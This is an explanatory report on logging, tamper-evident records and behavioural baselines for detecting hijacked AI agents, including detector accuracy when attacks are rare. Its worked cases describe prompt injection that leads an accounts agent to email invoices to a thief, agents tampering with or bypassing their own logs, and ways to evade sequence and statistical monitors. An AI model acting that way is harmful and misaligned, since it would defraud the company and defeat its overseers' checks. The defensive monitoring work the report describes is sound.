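The conventions grew out of tools that help developers find out why a program failed. A newsletter from the company TinyFish compares this with what an auditor needs. The agent's ID and version identify the software that ran, but no field records the person who authorised it to act or the limits they set. A tool call has fields for its arguments and result, but none for whether a policy permitted it or a person approved it. The conventions also have no approval event, so nothing links an approval to the action it covered.

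The conventions therefore include fields for the session, agent, model, tool, arguments, result and data source when recording the accounts agent's email. They have no fields for the finance manager or the clerk's approval, and the tool span has none for the mailbox token. These missing details distinguish an authorised email from a misuse of authority, and making that distinction is the difficulty with a confused deputy.

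OpenTelemetry permits custom fields, so a company can add its own. It should add them in the harness, where the approval happens, and copy the approval's reference number onto the tool span. Other organisations' software will not recognise these fields, so a detection rule that the company buys or borrows will not use them until someone adapts the rule.

### What Anthropic's agents export

Anthropic's products record some of what the conventions omit. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for Claude Code's logs, matches security questions to events:

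| What the security team wants to know | Claude Code event |
|---|---|
| Was a tool call allowed, and did a person, a setting or a script decide? | tool_decision |
| Did someone loosen the permission mode? | permission_mode_changed |
| Which command ran, and which files did it touch? | tool_result, with details switched on |
| Which outside tool servers did the agent connect to? | mcp_server_connection |
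| Where did a newly installed plugin come from? | plugin_installed |
| Did a login fail? | auth |

The permission_mode_changed event is worth writing a SIEM rule for early, because many Claude Code users run sessions with all permission checks bypassed. Every event carries a session ID, and a prompt ID links each user request to the steps that followed.

Claude Code doesn't export events until someone configures it to, and even then the events omit tool arguments and replace the names of tools on a user's own server with "mcp_tool". One setting restores the names and arguments, but Claude Code still cuts any single argument at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000, so an address at the end of a very long recipient list could be missing from the log. Shell commands still appear in full. A connected tool's arguments appear only in tool_result events, which cover calls that ran. If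 a clerk refuses to let an agent email a thief through such a tool, the log shows the refusal and the tool's name but not the address. The security team would especially want that address, because the attacker may try again. A company that puts its own gate in front of the tool can record the address there.

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, so it is closer to the accounts agent. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork's events record whether the user approved or rejected an action, or whether it started automatically under existing permissions. Current versions of the desktop app leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on. Some older versions included them if no policy was set, and Niemi, in a guide for the software company Elastic, describes Cowork as sending full details automatically.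 A team whose rules depend on those details could stop receiving them when the app updates.

The administrator's setting also doesn't apply to scheduled tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud or to sessions started on the web or a phone. These send only metadata. If the accounts agent ran as a scheduled cloud task and sent its email through a connected tool, the SIEM would receive a record that the agent had called a tool and whether the call succeeded, but not which connected tool it used or who it emailed.

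For some of these sessions, a company can get the content from Anthropic's servers instead. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an interface that returns whole transcripts, with prompts, responses, tool activity and a verified user ID. At launch, it did not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic describes the similarly named service for developers who build on the Claude Platform as a log of logins, settings and other administrative changes, which omits what users and models do. An accounts agent built on that platform would need its own harness to record that activity.

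### From the agent to the SIEM

The record of the email passes through several stages before anyone can write a rule about it. First, the harness has to emit it. For an existing product, this may take a few settings, but a company that builds on an agent framework may have to find where the code makes tool calls and add spans there. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, plus maintenance as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

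The events then go to a collector, a separate program that receives records from many agents, edits them and forwards them. This lets the company apply its data rules in one place instead of in each agent. The collector can remove passwords and bank details before the records reach the SIEM, where many more people can read them.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the collector deletes every email address, no rule can check whether the recipient was a supplier. The collector can instead replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, so the SIEM can compare the code with a list of supplier addresses encoded in the same way. If the codes were computed without a key, anybody could encode a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Investigators still need the real address, which can stay in restricted storage.

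Someone then has to translate the fields into the SIEM's own schema. Elastic offers a ready-made translation for Claude Code that files tool_result under "process", the category for running programs, and tool_decision under "iam", for identity and access management. These choices are reasonable, but an analyst who searches only the email category may miss an email that an agent sent through a tool. Like Elastic's schema, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework aims to give products from different vendors one set of categories.

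Even products that use OpenTelemetry may need some translation. Honeycomb notes that Claude Code fills in many of the standard AI fields but omits the agent's name and uses its own span names. The collector can supply the missing values. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released a stable version 1 of the language for writing such edits and promised that existing statements would keep working in all later 1.x versions. The company can therefore rely on its translation code for some time, although the field names it translates may change.

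### A rule that joins three logs

Once the agent's events are in the SIEM, an analyst can connect them with records from the login service, the network, the mail server and data-loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing files for confidential content. The records need a value in common. A message ID is better than a time, since two emails can leave in the same second and the systems' clocks may differ. To identify users, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends a permanent user ID over an email address, which can change when someone marries or moves department.

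A rule for the accounts agent might read:

```
for each send_email call C by accounts-agent:
    M = the mail server's record with C's message ID
    D = the data-loss scan of the attachment in M

    if M's recipient is not on the supplier list
    and (D finds invoices from two or more suppliers
         or D could not read the attachment):
            raise a high-priority alert
            attach to the alert:
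                everything the session read before C
                who approved C
                other sessions that read the same documents
```

This rule needs more than one log. The mail server records the recipient but not the contents of the file. The data-loss software can recognise the invoices but doesn't record that an agent sent them, or which document the agent had just read. Either half of the test alone would probably raise many false alarms, because new suppliers appear every month and staff have ordinary reasons to handle files with several suppliers' invoices.

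The rule would also catch report.csv, the file of raw invoice rows that the agent was going to send to the auditor, because the auditor is not on the supplier list and the scan would find rows from many suppliers. A correct table of totals should pass if the scan can tell totals from rows. If an analyst got tired of alerts about the auditor and exempted that address, the rule would no longer catch raw rows sent there.

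Requiring that the session had also read a document from outside the company would be useless for this agent. Its job is to read suppliers' documents, so nearly every session would meet that condition. The condition would narrow the alerts considerably for an agent that rarely reads outside text. For this agent, the alert should include the outside documents, because planted instructions arrive in them and including them helps the analyst find the planted note. If a language model summarises alerts for the analyst, it will also be exposed to the planted instructions.

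The rule depends on the message ID, which comes from the tool's result, and OpenTelemetry leaves results out by default. A team that writes its detection rules first can record only the optional fields those rules use.

### When the agent uses someone else's account

Anthropic explains that Claude Code's events carry the identity of the developer who started the session, rather than that of a separate service account, so the developer's company can trace a command to a person. But other systems may record only the developer's account. If Claude Code uses the developer's credentials to change a file on a shared server, the server's log may look the same as if the developer had typed the change. The developer may then have to answer for a change that an attacker's note caused Claude Code to make, and UEBA software that monitors the account will mix the developer's pattern of work with Claude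 Code's very different one.

Events can also fail to identify the person using the agent. When a developer connects Claude Code with an API key, or through one of three large cloud services, the session has no Claude account, so its events identify only the session and the installation, using a random number stored in a file on the developer's machine. If someone deletes the file, the next run creates a new, unrelated number. An agent with permission to run commands could presumably also delete it. Administrators can link events to a person by adding each person's identity to centrally managed settings, or by routing sessions through a gateway that adds the identity from the company's login system and ignores any conflicting value set by the user.

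The accounts agent has the opposite problem. It has its own mailbox, so the mail server's log identifies the agent. But if five people give it work, the log doesn't show whose job produced the email. Hardy's compiler carried authority from two parties, and an investigator needs a log that names both.

For this reason, the record of the email has separate fields for the agent, the person and the credential. The company could go further and issue a new, short-lived mailbox token for each session. The mail server would log the token with each message, and the service that issued it would record which session and person it was for. An investigator could then trace the email to the finance manager's job even if the agent's own log were missing. After a hijack, the company could also revoke that token without stopping everyone else's work.

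### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

An attacker who hijacks an agent has a reason to tamper with its log. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs. This is difficult on a developer's laptop because the agent may run commands with the developer's permissions, and the logging software runs on the same machine.

Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, a developer's setting could divert one type of record away from the collector that the company had chosen. Claude Code now removes conflicting settings at startup when an administrator has fixed the destination. A developer's setting can still switch the export off unless the administrator locks that as well. An agent with access to a settings file may be able to change anything in it that a developer can. Claude Code also does not pass its export settings to the programs it launches, so a script that the agent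 runs does not inherit the password for the collector.

Exporting records quickly limits what an attacker can erase. Claude Code exports its log events every five seconds by default, so a program that killed it might destroy the last few seconds of the record, but not the events already exported. Transcripts on the vendor's servers are another copy that the agent can't reach.

None of this helps if the harness never recorded the action. If the agent finds the mailbox password in a file and sends the email with its own script, the agent's log contains a shell command but no call to send_email, so the rule that joins the three logs never runs. The mail server, which the agent does not control, still has the message.

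The company can find such cases by comparing the two logs every hour. If the mail server lists 214 messages from the agent's mailbox and the agent's log lists 213, either something sent a message outside the harness or the agent's log lost an event, and both deserve an alert. An email that appears in the agent's log but that the mail server never handled suggests a failed delivery or a false record. This comparison takes little computation and needs no model of normal behaviour, but it works only for tools that keep their own records and identify their callers. TinyFish cites a scan of roughly 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, all of which lacked authentication and so could not reliably record who called them.

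### A proposal for signed agent events

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent events that would make tampering visible. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI submitted it as an individual. It is not a standard, and the task force has not endorsed it. The first version, from April 2026, was set to expire on 17 October.

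Each event names the agent and the system it runs on, and has a time, a sequence number, a type and details such as the tool and its arguments. It also contains a hash of the event before it:

previous hash in event n = SHA-256(event n − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint, which changes if the data changes even slightly. The agent or the system that runs it then signs the event with a secret key, and the collector rejects any event without a valid signature.

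In the accounts example, event 211 records the agent reading the supplier's document, event 212 records it sending the email, and event 213 records it updating the ledger. If an attacker changes the recipient in event 212, that event's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in event 213. If the attacker deletes event 212, the numbers jump from 211 to 213 and the fingerprint stored in event 213 matches no event in the log.

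The chain does not reveal events deleted from its end. If an attacker deletes event 212 and blocks everything after it, there is no mismatch to find, so the collector also needs to notice when an agent that should be working stops reporting. Someone who steals the signing key could rewrite events and rebuild the chain from that point undetected, unless the collector already holds the originals. A valid signature shows who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true, so an agent with its own key could sign a false description of what it did. The proposal allows either the agent or the system around it to sign, and the second option is safer for this reason.

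Sharif recommends rejecting events whose time is more than 300 seconds from the collector's, which stops attackers from replaying old ones. This would also reject genuine events delayed by a ten-minute network failure, so they would need a separate procedure. The law may require a company to erase personal data, which can partly break the chain, according to the draft.

The draft's required fields do not include the person the agent acts for or the approval of a tool call, which is the main omission in the OpenTelemetry conventions too. When one agent starts another, the parent signs a record of the delegation, and the child may not have wider powers than the parent. Events can travel in three formats that existing SIEM products accept, which would spare companies some translation work. The draft also covers how to exchange behavioural baselines and announce that an agent's key is no longer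 trustworthy.

The draft's one complete example is a hypothetical shopping agent that normally makes payments of around $40, at a rate of eight events a minute. A planted instruction makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient, with 15 events in 30 seconds. That is almost four times the usual rate, and the recipient, amount and payment method are all unusual. The draft reports no tests. This is an easy case because the attack is large, fast and repeated, whereas the accounts agent's single email would hardly change its rate of activity.

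## How a baseline of normal agent behaviour is built

When building a baseline, the company chooses whose behaviour to profile, what to measure, how long to watch, and how unusual a session must be to raise an alert. Whether the baseline catches the accounts agent's one email to a stranger depends on these choices.

### Whose behaviour, and which parts of it

A baseline can describe one agent, a class of similar agents, or one agent working for one person. Suppose the finance manager uses the accounts agent for month-end jobs of a hundred invoices, and four clerks use it for smaller daily batches. With a shared baseline, a hundred invoices in a clerk's session would count as normal because the manager's jobs are that large. Separate baselines would be tighter, but each would be built from less data.

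*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns even narrower policies, one for each tool in each agent. A research agent may use a file-reading tool for office documents while an IT support agent uses the same tool for system configuration files. A merged policy would let each agent read the other's files.

The logs also have to identify the chosen unit. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from a SIEM vendor, describes an agent that appears as an API key in one system, a service account in a database and a mailbox in email. The software treats these as three entities and cannot reliably connect them, so it has no description of the agent as a whole.

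The next choice is the features, which are the measurements that make up the baseline. For the accounts agent they might be:

| Feature | In a normal month | A change worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Document reader, ledger, email | First use of a shell command |
| Order of calls | Reads the purchase order before emailing about an invoice | Emails without reading it |
| Volume | About 6 emails a session | 30 emails |
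| Destinations | About 60 supplier addresses | An address it has never used |
| Data touched | One supplier's invoices at a time | Every supplier's invoices |
| Hours | Runs when the schedule or a clerk starts it | A run that nobody started |
| Refusals | The gate refuses a call about once a week | Five refusals in one session |

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds to the baseline the number of reasoning steps an agent takes and how often it hands work to a person. These measures may reveal a fault before they reveal an attack. For example, a model update that makes the agent less capable could raise both numbers.

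### Watching a clean period

The company then has to observe the agent while it behaves normally. AWS recommends doing this for two to four weeks. Exabeam says most of its baselines need about 14 days, although some rules need 7 or 28 and others work immediately.

The number of runs may matter more than the number of days. Abaev and colleagues used 60 normal inputs for each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support system. Their software learned from the recorded runs which tools could follow which, what patterns the arguments followed, how long steps lasted and at what hours the agent worked. With only ten inputs, the learned pattern for the file-writing tool accepted practically any text. A reconciliation that runs once a month would take five years to produce 60 examples, so the company would have to create most of them as test jobs.

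In its main test, AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal runs. Half of those rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The test was small, and a person should still read the policies such software learns. The published example policy is supposed to restrict a tool to text files in two folders, but the last option in its pattern matches a text file in any folder.

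All of this assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the clean period. If the accounts agent is already sending invoices to a thief, the thief's address becomes one of its normal destinations. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare behaviour or having IT staff review it. Leaving out rare addresses would exclude a thief who received one email, but it would also exclude a genuine supplier who sends one invoice a year and keep a thief who received an email every day. For destinations, the company's own supplier list is better than observation, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

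Even a careful review of an agent's behaviour cannot find a compromise that has not yet affected that behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a backdoor hidden in a model's weights produces no unusual behaviour until something triggers it.

### Thirty emails, and then seven

Suppose each session covers one morning's batch of supplier documents. Over a clean month, the agent sends an average of 6 emails a session, with a standard deviation of 2. (The standard deviation measures how widely sessions spread around the average.) A simple statistical detector computes a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

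z = (emails in this session − average) ÷ standard deviation

If a hijacked agent sends its usual 6 emails and then mails invoice files to 24 outsiders, the score is:

z = (30 − 6) ÷ 2 = 12

With the threshold at 3, any session with more than 12 emails raises an alert, and this one is far beyond it. But the planted note in document 0932 asks for only one extra email:

z = (7 − 6) ÷ 2 = 0.5

This session looks entirely ordinary. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag roughly a third of innocent sessions.

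A threshold of 3 is only a convention, and it works best when the counts follow a bell curve. The accounts agent's counts probably don't, because month-end is busier. The company could instead set the threshold at the level that 99% of clean sessions stayed below, and expect about 1% of innocent sessions to exceed it. But if it did this for seven features that vary independently, about 6.8% of innocent sessions would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99⁷). Detectors therefore often combine several weak signals before they raise an alert, which again favours an attacker who changes only one thing.

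### What order and content add

A sequence model uses the order of the calls instead of their number. The simplest kind counts how often one tool follows another. If the accounts agent reads the purchase order after 98% of invoices and goes straight to email after 0.5%, a session that skips the purchase order looks unusual. The sequence model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of detection for people and machines, raises an alert whenever the next event is not among the most likely ones.

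An attacker who knows the job can get around this by adding "check the purchase order first" to the planted note. The agent then reads the document, the invoice and the purchase order before sending an email, as it does when a supplier's figures are wrong. Only the address and the attachment differ, so the baseline has to include them. The attacker's address has never appeared before, and in every normal email the attached invoice belonged to the supplier receiving it.

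Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content of tool calls and responses helps a model detect attacks. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only the tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each response reached 0.64. The same type of model reached 0.917 when it used the text of the arguments and responses.

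But the detector caught only 37% of 57 attacks that changed nothing except a tool's input, compared with 87% of those that changed both input and output. The accounts email resembles the harder case, since it is a normal call with a different address. Zavrak converts text into numbers that represent its general meaning, and a small change to one argument may barely alter them. A direct check of whether the agent has written to the address before would avoid this problem. (The detector also learned from labelled attacks, which few companies have for their own agents.)

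Averaging the steps of a session also hides attacks, because one harmful step in a session of ten contributes only a tenth of the average. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested this approach with Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points that separate from the rest after few splits as unusual. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.53, lower than the score of about 0.63 that flagging every session in that test would have achieved.

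Advani's own model reads the steps in order and scored 0.92. It checks whether the plan suits the task and tries to reconstruct the sequence from a compressed summary, which is harder for sequences unlike those it learned from. The compression also makes it weaker on long sessions, with F1 falling from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten. A language model wrote the anomalies in this test, and some were obvious, such as closing a music app halfway through a search for songs. The results are a good reason not to average steps, but they are weak evidence of how many real hijacks the model would catch.

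### Four families of detector

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The fields of a call, and lists such as approved suppliers | Match or no match | Covers only what somebody thought of |
| Counts and statistics | Totals per session or hour, and values seen before | Distance from normal, or "never seen before" | One extra action barely changes a total |
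| Sequence models | Tool calls in order, sometimes with their text | How unlikely the sequence is | A harmful email can follow the usual order |
| Language model as judge | The user's request and the agent's calls | A judgement, sometimes with a reason | Vague requests, slower checks, and planted text if the judge reads it |

Hand-written rules don't need a clean period of activity to learn from, so they can protect a new agent from its first day. They are the best way to detect behaviour that is always abnormal, such as an attempt by the accounts agent to change its own permissions. Rules become hard to maintain when an agent has many legitimate ways to do a job.

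A language model that acts as a judge needs no record of the agent's past either. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes one example, AlignmentCheck, which is part of Meta's LlamaFirewall. It gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the latest step serves some aim other than the user's. In the paper's version, the model receives tool names and arguments but not tool results, so the supplier's hidden note never reaches it. Claude Code's classifier leaves out tool results for the same reason. Both struggle when the request doesn't make clear what is allowed. For example, "Reconcile the invoices" might well include emailing a supplier's new accountant.

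Language-model judges are slower than small trained models. In Advani's tests, the judges took 557 to 892 milliseconds per session, while Trajectory Guard took 32. The best judge was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard, with an F1 of 0.95. A half-second delay probably matters little before an agent sends an email, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour.

### TraceAegis: learned order plus learned conditions

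*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned order of tool calls with conditions on their content. It works from the calls and responses that a gateway records, so it doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, uses a tool to match them to departments, and fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact the two departments in either order. A simple sequence model might flag the less common order as suspicious.

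TraceAegis avoids this in three steps:

1. It assigns each tool a level, based on where the tool appears in past sessions. The symptom lookup comes first and the recommendation second. The departments share the third level because their order varies.
2. It splits each session into short paths that pass down through the levels. The patient's session becomes one path that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
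3. A language model writes the conditions for each path and merges similar cases. One past session links knee pain to orthopaedics and another links arm pain to it, so the merged rule accepts either symptom.

TraceAegis first checks whether each path in a new session has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the details with the learned conditions. For example, a session fails the first check if it contacts a department before looking up the symptoms. It fails the second if it follows the usual path but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

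The same method could catch the accounts agent's email. Going from document to invoice to purchase order to email is normal, so the email passes the check on the order of steps. But the learned condition might be that the agent emails a supplier about that supplier's own invoice, and an email to a stranger's address doesn't meet that condition.

However, the comparison instructions are lenient. Two sets of details match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, and the model may ignore extra items. An email that attaches the right supplier's invoice along with every other supplier's might therefore pass. A company that copies the design should make the attachment condition strict.

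Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that files procurement requests, with 300 abnormal sessions for each. They tried five language models. The results for the best one in each case were:

| | Hospital agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| New and malicious sequences caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Normal sequences with wrong details caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
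| Innocent sessions flagged, calculated from the scores | About 3% | About 6% |

Splitting sessions into paths and using conditions both improved TraceAegis's results. For the hospital agent, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the splitting and to 0.908 without the conditions. Results also depended on the language model. With the smallest of the five models, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 procurement sessions with wrong details.

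TraceAegis was also tested in an exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences of this kind, but no false-alarm figure is given.

These agents are unusually easy to profile because the hospital agent follows a fixed workflow and the procurement agent follows a tree of company departments. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that about half the sessions in the main test were abnormal, which makes alerts look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. The accounts agent's work is probably regular enough for this method, but a personal assistant that plans a holiday in the morning and disputes a phone bill in the afternoon follows few stable paths from which to build a baseline.

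### Why agents are harder to profile than people or servers

In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the software company Splunk, Sharad explains why existing baselines fit agents badly. A baseline designed for people may produce many false alarms because agents work so fast. One designed for ordinary automation may miss real anomalies because a script repeats its steps, while an agent can change its next step based on the last result.

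The same request can also lead to different actions. In the AgentGuardian tests, the agents made up file names or chose irrelevant tools in 6 of 80 normal runs. The software flagged all six, although none involved an attack. When Abaev and colleagues switched to a smaller underlying model but kept the tools and the job the same, the number rose to 37, so changing the model had changed what was normal.

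A company can deal with such changes by keeping a separate baseline for each version of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools. After an update, it can run a fixed set of test jobs on both the old and new versions and compare the results before using the new one on real invoices. AWS recommends linking anomalies to model and configuration changes, so that an analyst who gets forty alerts on Tuesday can see that the agent was updated on Monday. This is straightforward because the record of each email already includes the agent's version.

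Versioned baselines don't account for changes in the work itself, such as when the company gains suppliers or invoices increase before a holiday. With a fixed baseline, ordinary growth would eventually make every day look abnormal. AWS recommends a rolling window, which drops old data as new data arrives. It suggests weekly windows for agents still in development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

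A rolling window can also make an attack look normal. The first email to the thief's address raises a "never seen before" alert. If the analyst dismisses or misses it, the address enters the baseline and the next fifty emails raise no alert. A patient attacker could also increase the number of emails gradually, so that the baseline rises with it. To prevent this, the company could add new addresses to the baseline only after someone confirms them, and occasionally compare current behaviour with a much older baseline.

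Many agents also stop running before they have enough history for a baseline. Exabeam acknowledges that an agent created for one task may run for hours or days and never reach the age at which Exabeam's baseline rules start. Some agents run for only minutes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that current agent frameworks don't keep baselines across sessions, so another system has to store them.

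Peer groups can partly make up for a new agent's lack of history. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains that its Sentinel SIEM compares a user's activity with the user's own history, with that of peers and with the whole organisation. A company could judge a new invoice agent by the history of every agent built from the same template. But the group has to be narrow, because if it includes an agent that writes to hundreds of customers, an invoice agent that does the same will look normal.

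### Making the agent easier to predict

A company can limit the actions available to an unpredictable agent instead of building a better model of its behaviour. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Sentry* that most agents serve specific purposes and don't need unlimited combinations of actions. For example, an email agent may be able to forward a message and then delete it. Few legitimate jobs require this combination, and an attacker could use it to steal a message and hide the theft.

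Agent-Sentry learns from past runs which tools an agent calls and where each argument comes from. This helps the accounts agent because a supplier's address normally comes from the supplier list, while the thief's address came from a supplier's document. Agent-Sentry allows clearly normal actions and blocks clearly abnormal ones. For uncertain actions, it checks whether the sensitive arguments have familiar values from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining cases, such as when a genuine supplier gives a new address in a document.

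On two sets of test tasks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let 95.1% of normal runs proceed. One weakness is that the agent itself reports where its arguments came from. A hijacked agent could report this falsely, so Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust those reports. An independent record of file ancestry, like the one in Hossain and colleagues' monitor, would be safer.

For the accounts department, narrowing could mean splitting the work between two agents. One would read supplier documents and update the ledger, without using email. The other would send queries to suppliers from a template. Any attempt by the first agent to send email would be abnormal from its first day, so detecting it would require no clean period or threshold. The company could also just remove that agent's permission to send email.

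### What SIEM vendors sell

Vendors have begun to sell these methods. Chelmo (2026), in *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics*, claims that Exabeam was the first SIEM vendor to offer behavioural analytics for agents, with detections released on 6 January. Chelmo mainly argues that an agent's steps need to be joined into sessions, because a single event rarely reveals misuse. Many of the detections flag first occurrences, such as the first time a user's activity violates an AI platform's safety rules.

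In April, Exabeam extended the product to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). But the company's white paper describes Copilot's own activity as only partly observable.

The white paper's sample detections include unusual numbers of AI requests, unusual use of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), first use of a tool, and prompt injection attempts. A single email to a thief might trigger none of them. If the accounts agent has its own user account, Exabeam says its full set of rules for human users also applies, including those for unusual destinations and large data exports.

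Exabeam says much of its product is unfinished for agents that use several credentials. In one scenario, an attacker uses a code review agent's stolen credentials to approve malicious changes. The current product can flag a first-time tool call or a spike in activity, but the company is still developing the software needed to detect a more telling sign, an approval with no code analysis before it.

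Sharad argues that Splunk's customers don't need a new discipline, because the methods for finding malicious insiders also work on agents once the logs are good enough. Sharad's evidence is a training session in which Splunk's product catches a simulated attack. Neither Sharad nor Exabeam's white paper gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. A buyer could ask for both, measured on sessions from its own agents with a few harmless simulated hijacks added, including at least one that sends a single email.

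## How well baselines find hijacked agents when attacks are rare

The chance that an alert about the accounts agent is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare hijacks are. When hijacks are rare, a detector that does well in a published test can still produce alerts that are almost all false.

### From error rates to false alerts

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are right. It depends on three other numbers. Prevalence is the share of all sessions in which an attacker hijacked the agent, recall is the share of those sessions that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags:

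precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues measured these rates for several detectors of hijacked agents. One had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. Suppose it checks 1,000 sessions at a prevalence of 2%:

- 20 sessions are hijacked, and it flags about 15 of them (20 × 0.771).
- 980 sessions are innocent, and it flags about 188 of them (980 × 0.192).

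The security team gets about 203 alerts, of which 15 are right. Precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 sessions contain one hijack. The detector still raises about 192 false alerts, and precision falls to 0.004, or one true alert in 250. This lower prevalence may be closer to what the accounts department faces. The rough model of damage assumed ten hijacks a year, which would be 0.1% of sessions if the agent ran 10,000 times a year.

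By the same formula, a detector with a recall of 0.771 must flag no more than 1.6% of innocent sessions at 2% prevalence, or 0.08% at 0.1% prevalence, for at least half its alerts to be correct. Better recall helps much less than a lower false-positive rate. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a language-model check that compares an agent's tool calls with the user's request. With some models, it caught 99.8% of attacks in OpenAI's own test set at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those rates would give a precision of 67% at 2% prevalence, but only 9% at 0.1%.

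Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases.

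Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem remained more than twenty years later. It now affects detectors for AI agents too. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests one that flags at least 24.7% of innocent activity, so even if attacks made up 1% of activity, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be right.

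### Tests in which attacks are common

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and Agent-Sentry. In test sets that contained both innocent and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source. The search was not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

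If half the sessions in a test were hijacked, about 80% of the alerts from the detector in the worked example would be correct. At the error rates TraceAegis achieved on the hospital agent, about 40% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and about 3% if 0.1% were.

AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it compares hijacked and innocent sessions in pairs, one of each, however rare hijacks are. The detector in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.879.

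To study what this hides, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *AgentDrift* (2026). This benchmark contains 12,536 sessions, written by a language model, in which agents work on email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them the agent follows a planted instruction, and in another 1,500 it reads one and resists. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, then applied that threshold to 831 hijacked and 825 innocent sessions that they had kept aside:

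| Detector and its input | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: session length, variety of tools, size of results and similar totals | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 294 | 0.054 |
| Tool counts: the same, plus how often the agent calls each tool | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 203 | 0.076 |
| Sequence: the order of the tools, plus the behaviour totals | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 58 | 0.238 |
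| Full text: words in arguments and results | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 15 | 1.000 |

The sequence detector improves precision to almost one in four, but it misses about a third of the hijacks. The full-text detector raised no false alarms in 825 innocent sessions, but its results on a second benchmark suggest that it does not solve the problem. The test is also small enough that the true false-positive rate could still be around 0.4%, which would make more than four in five alerts false at 0.1% prevalence.

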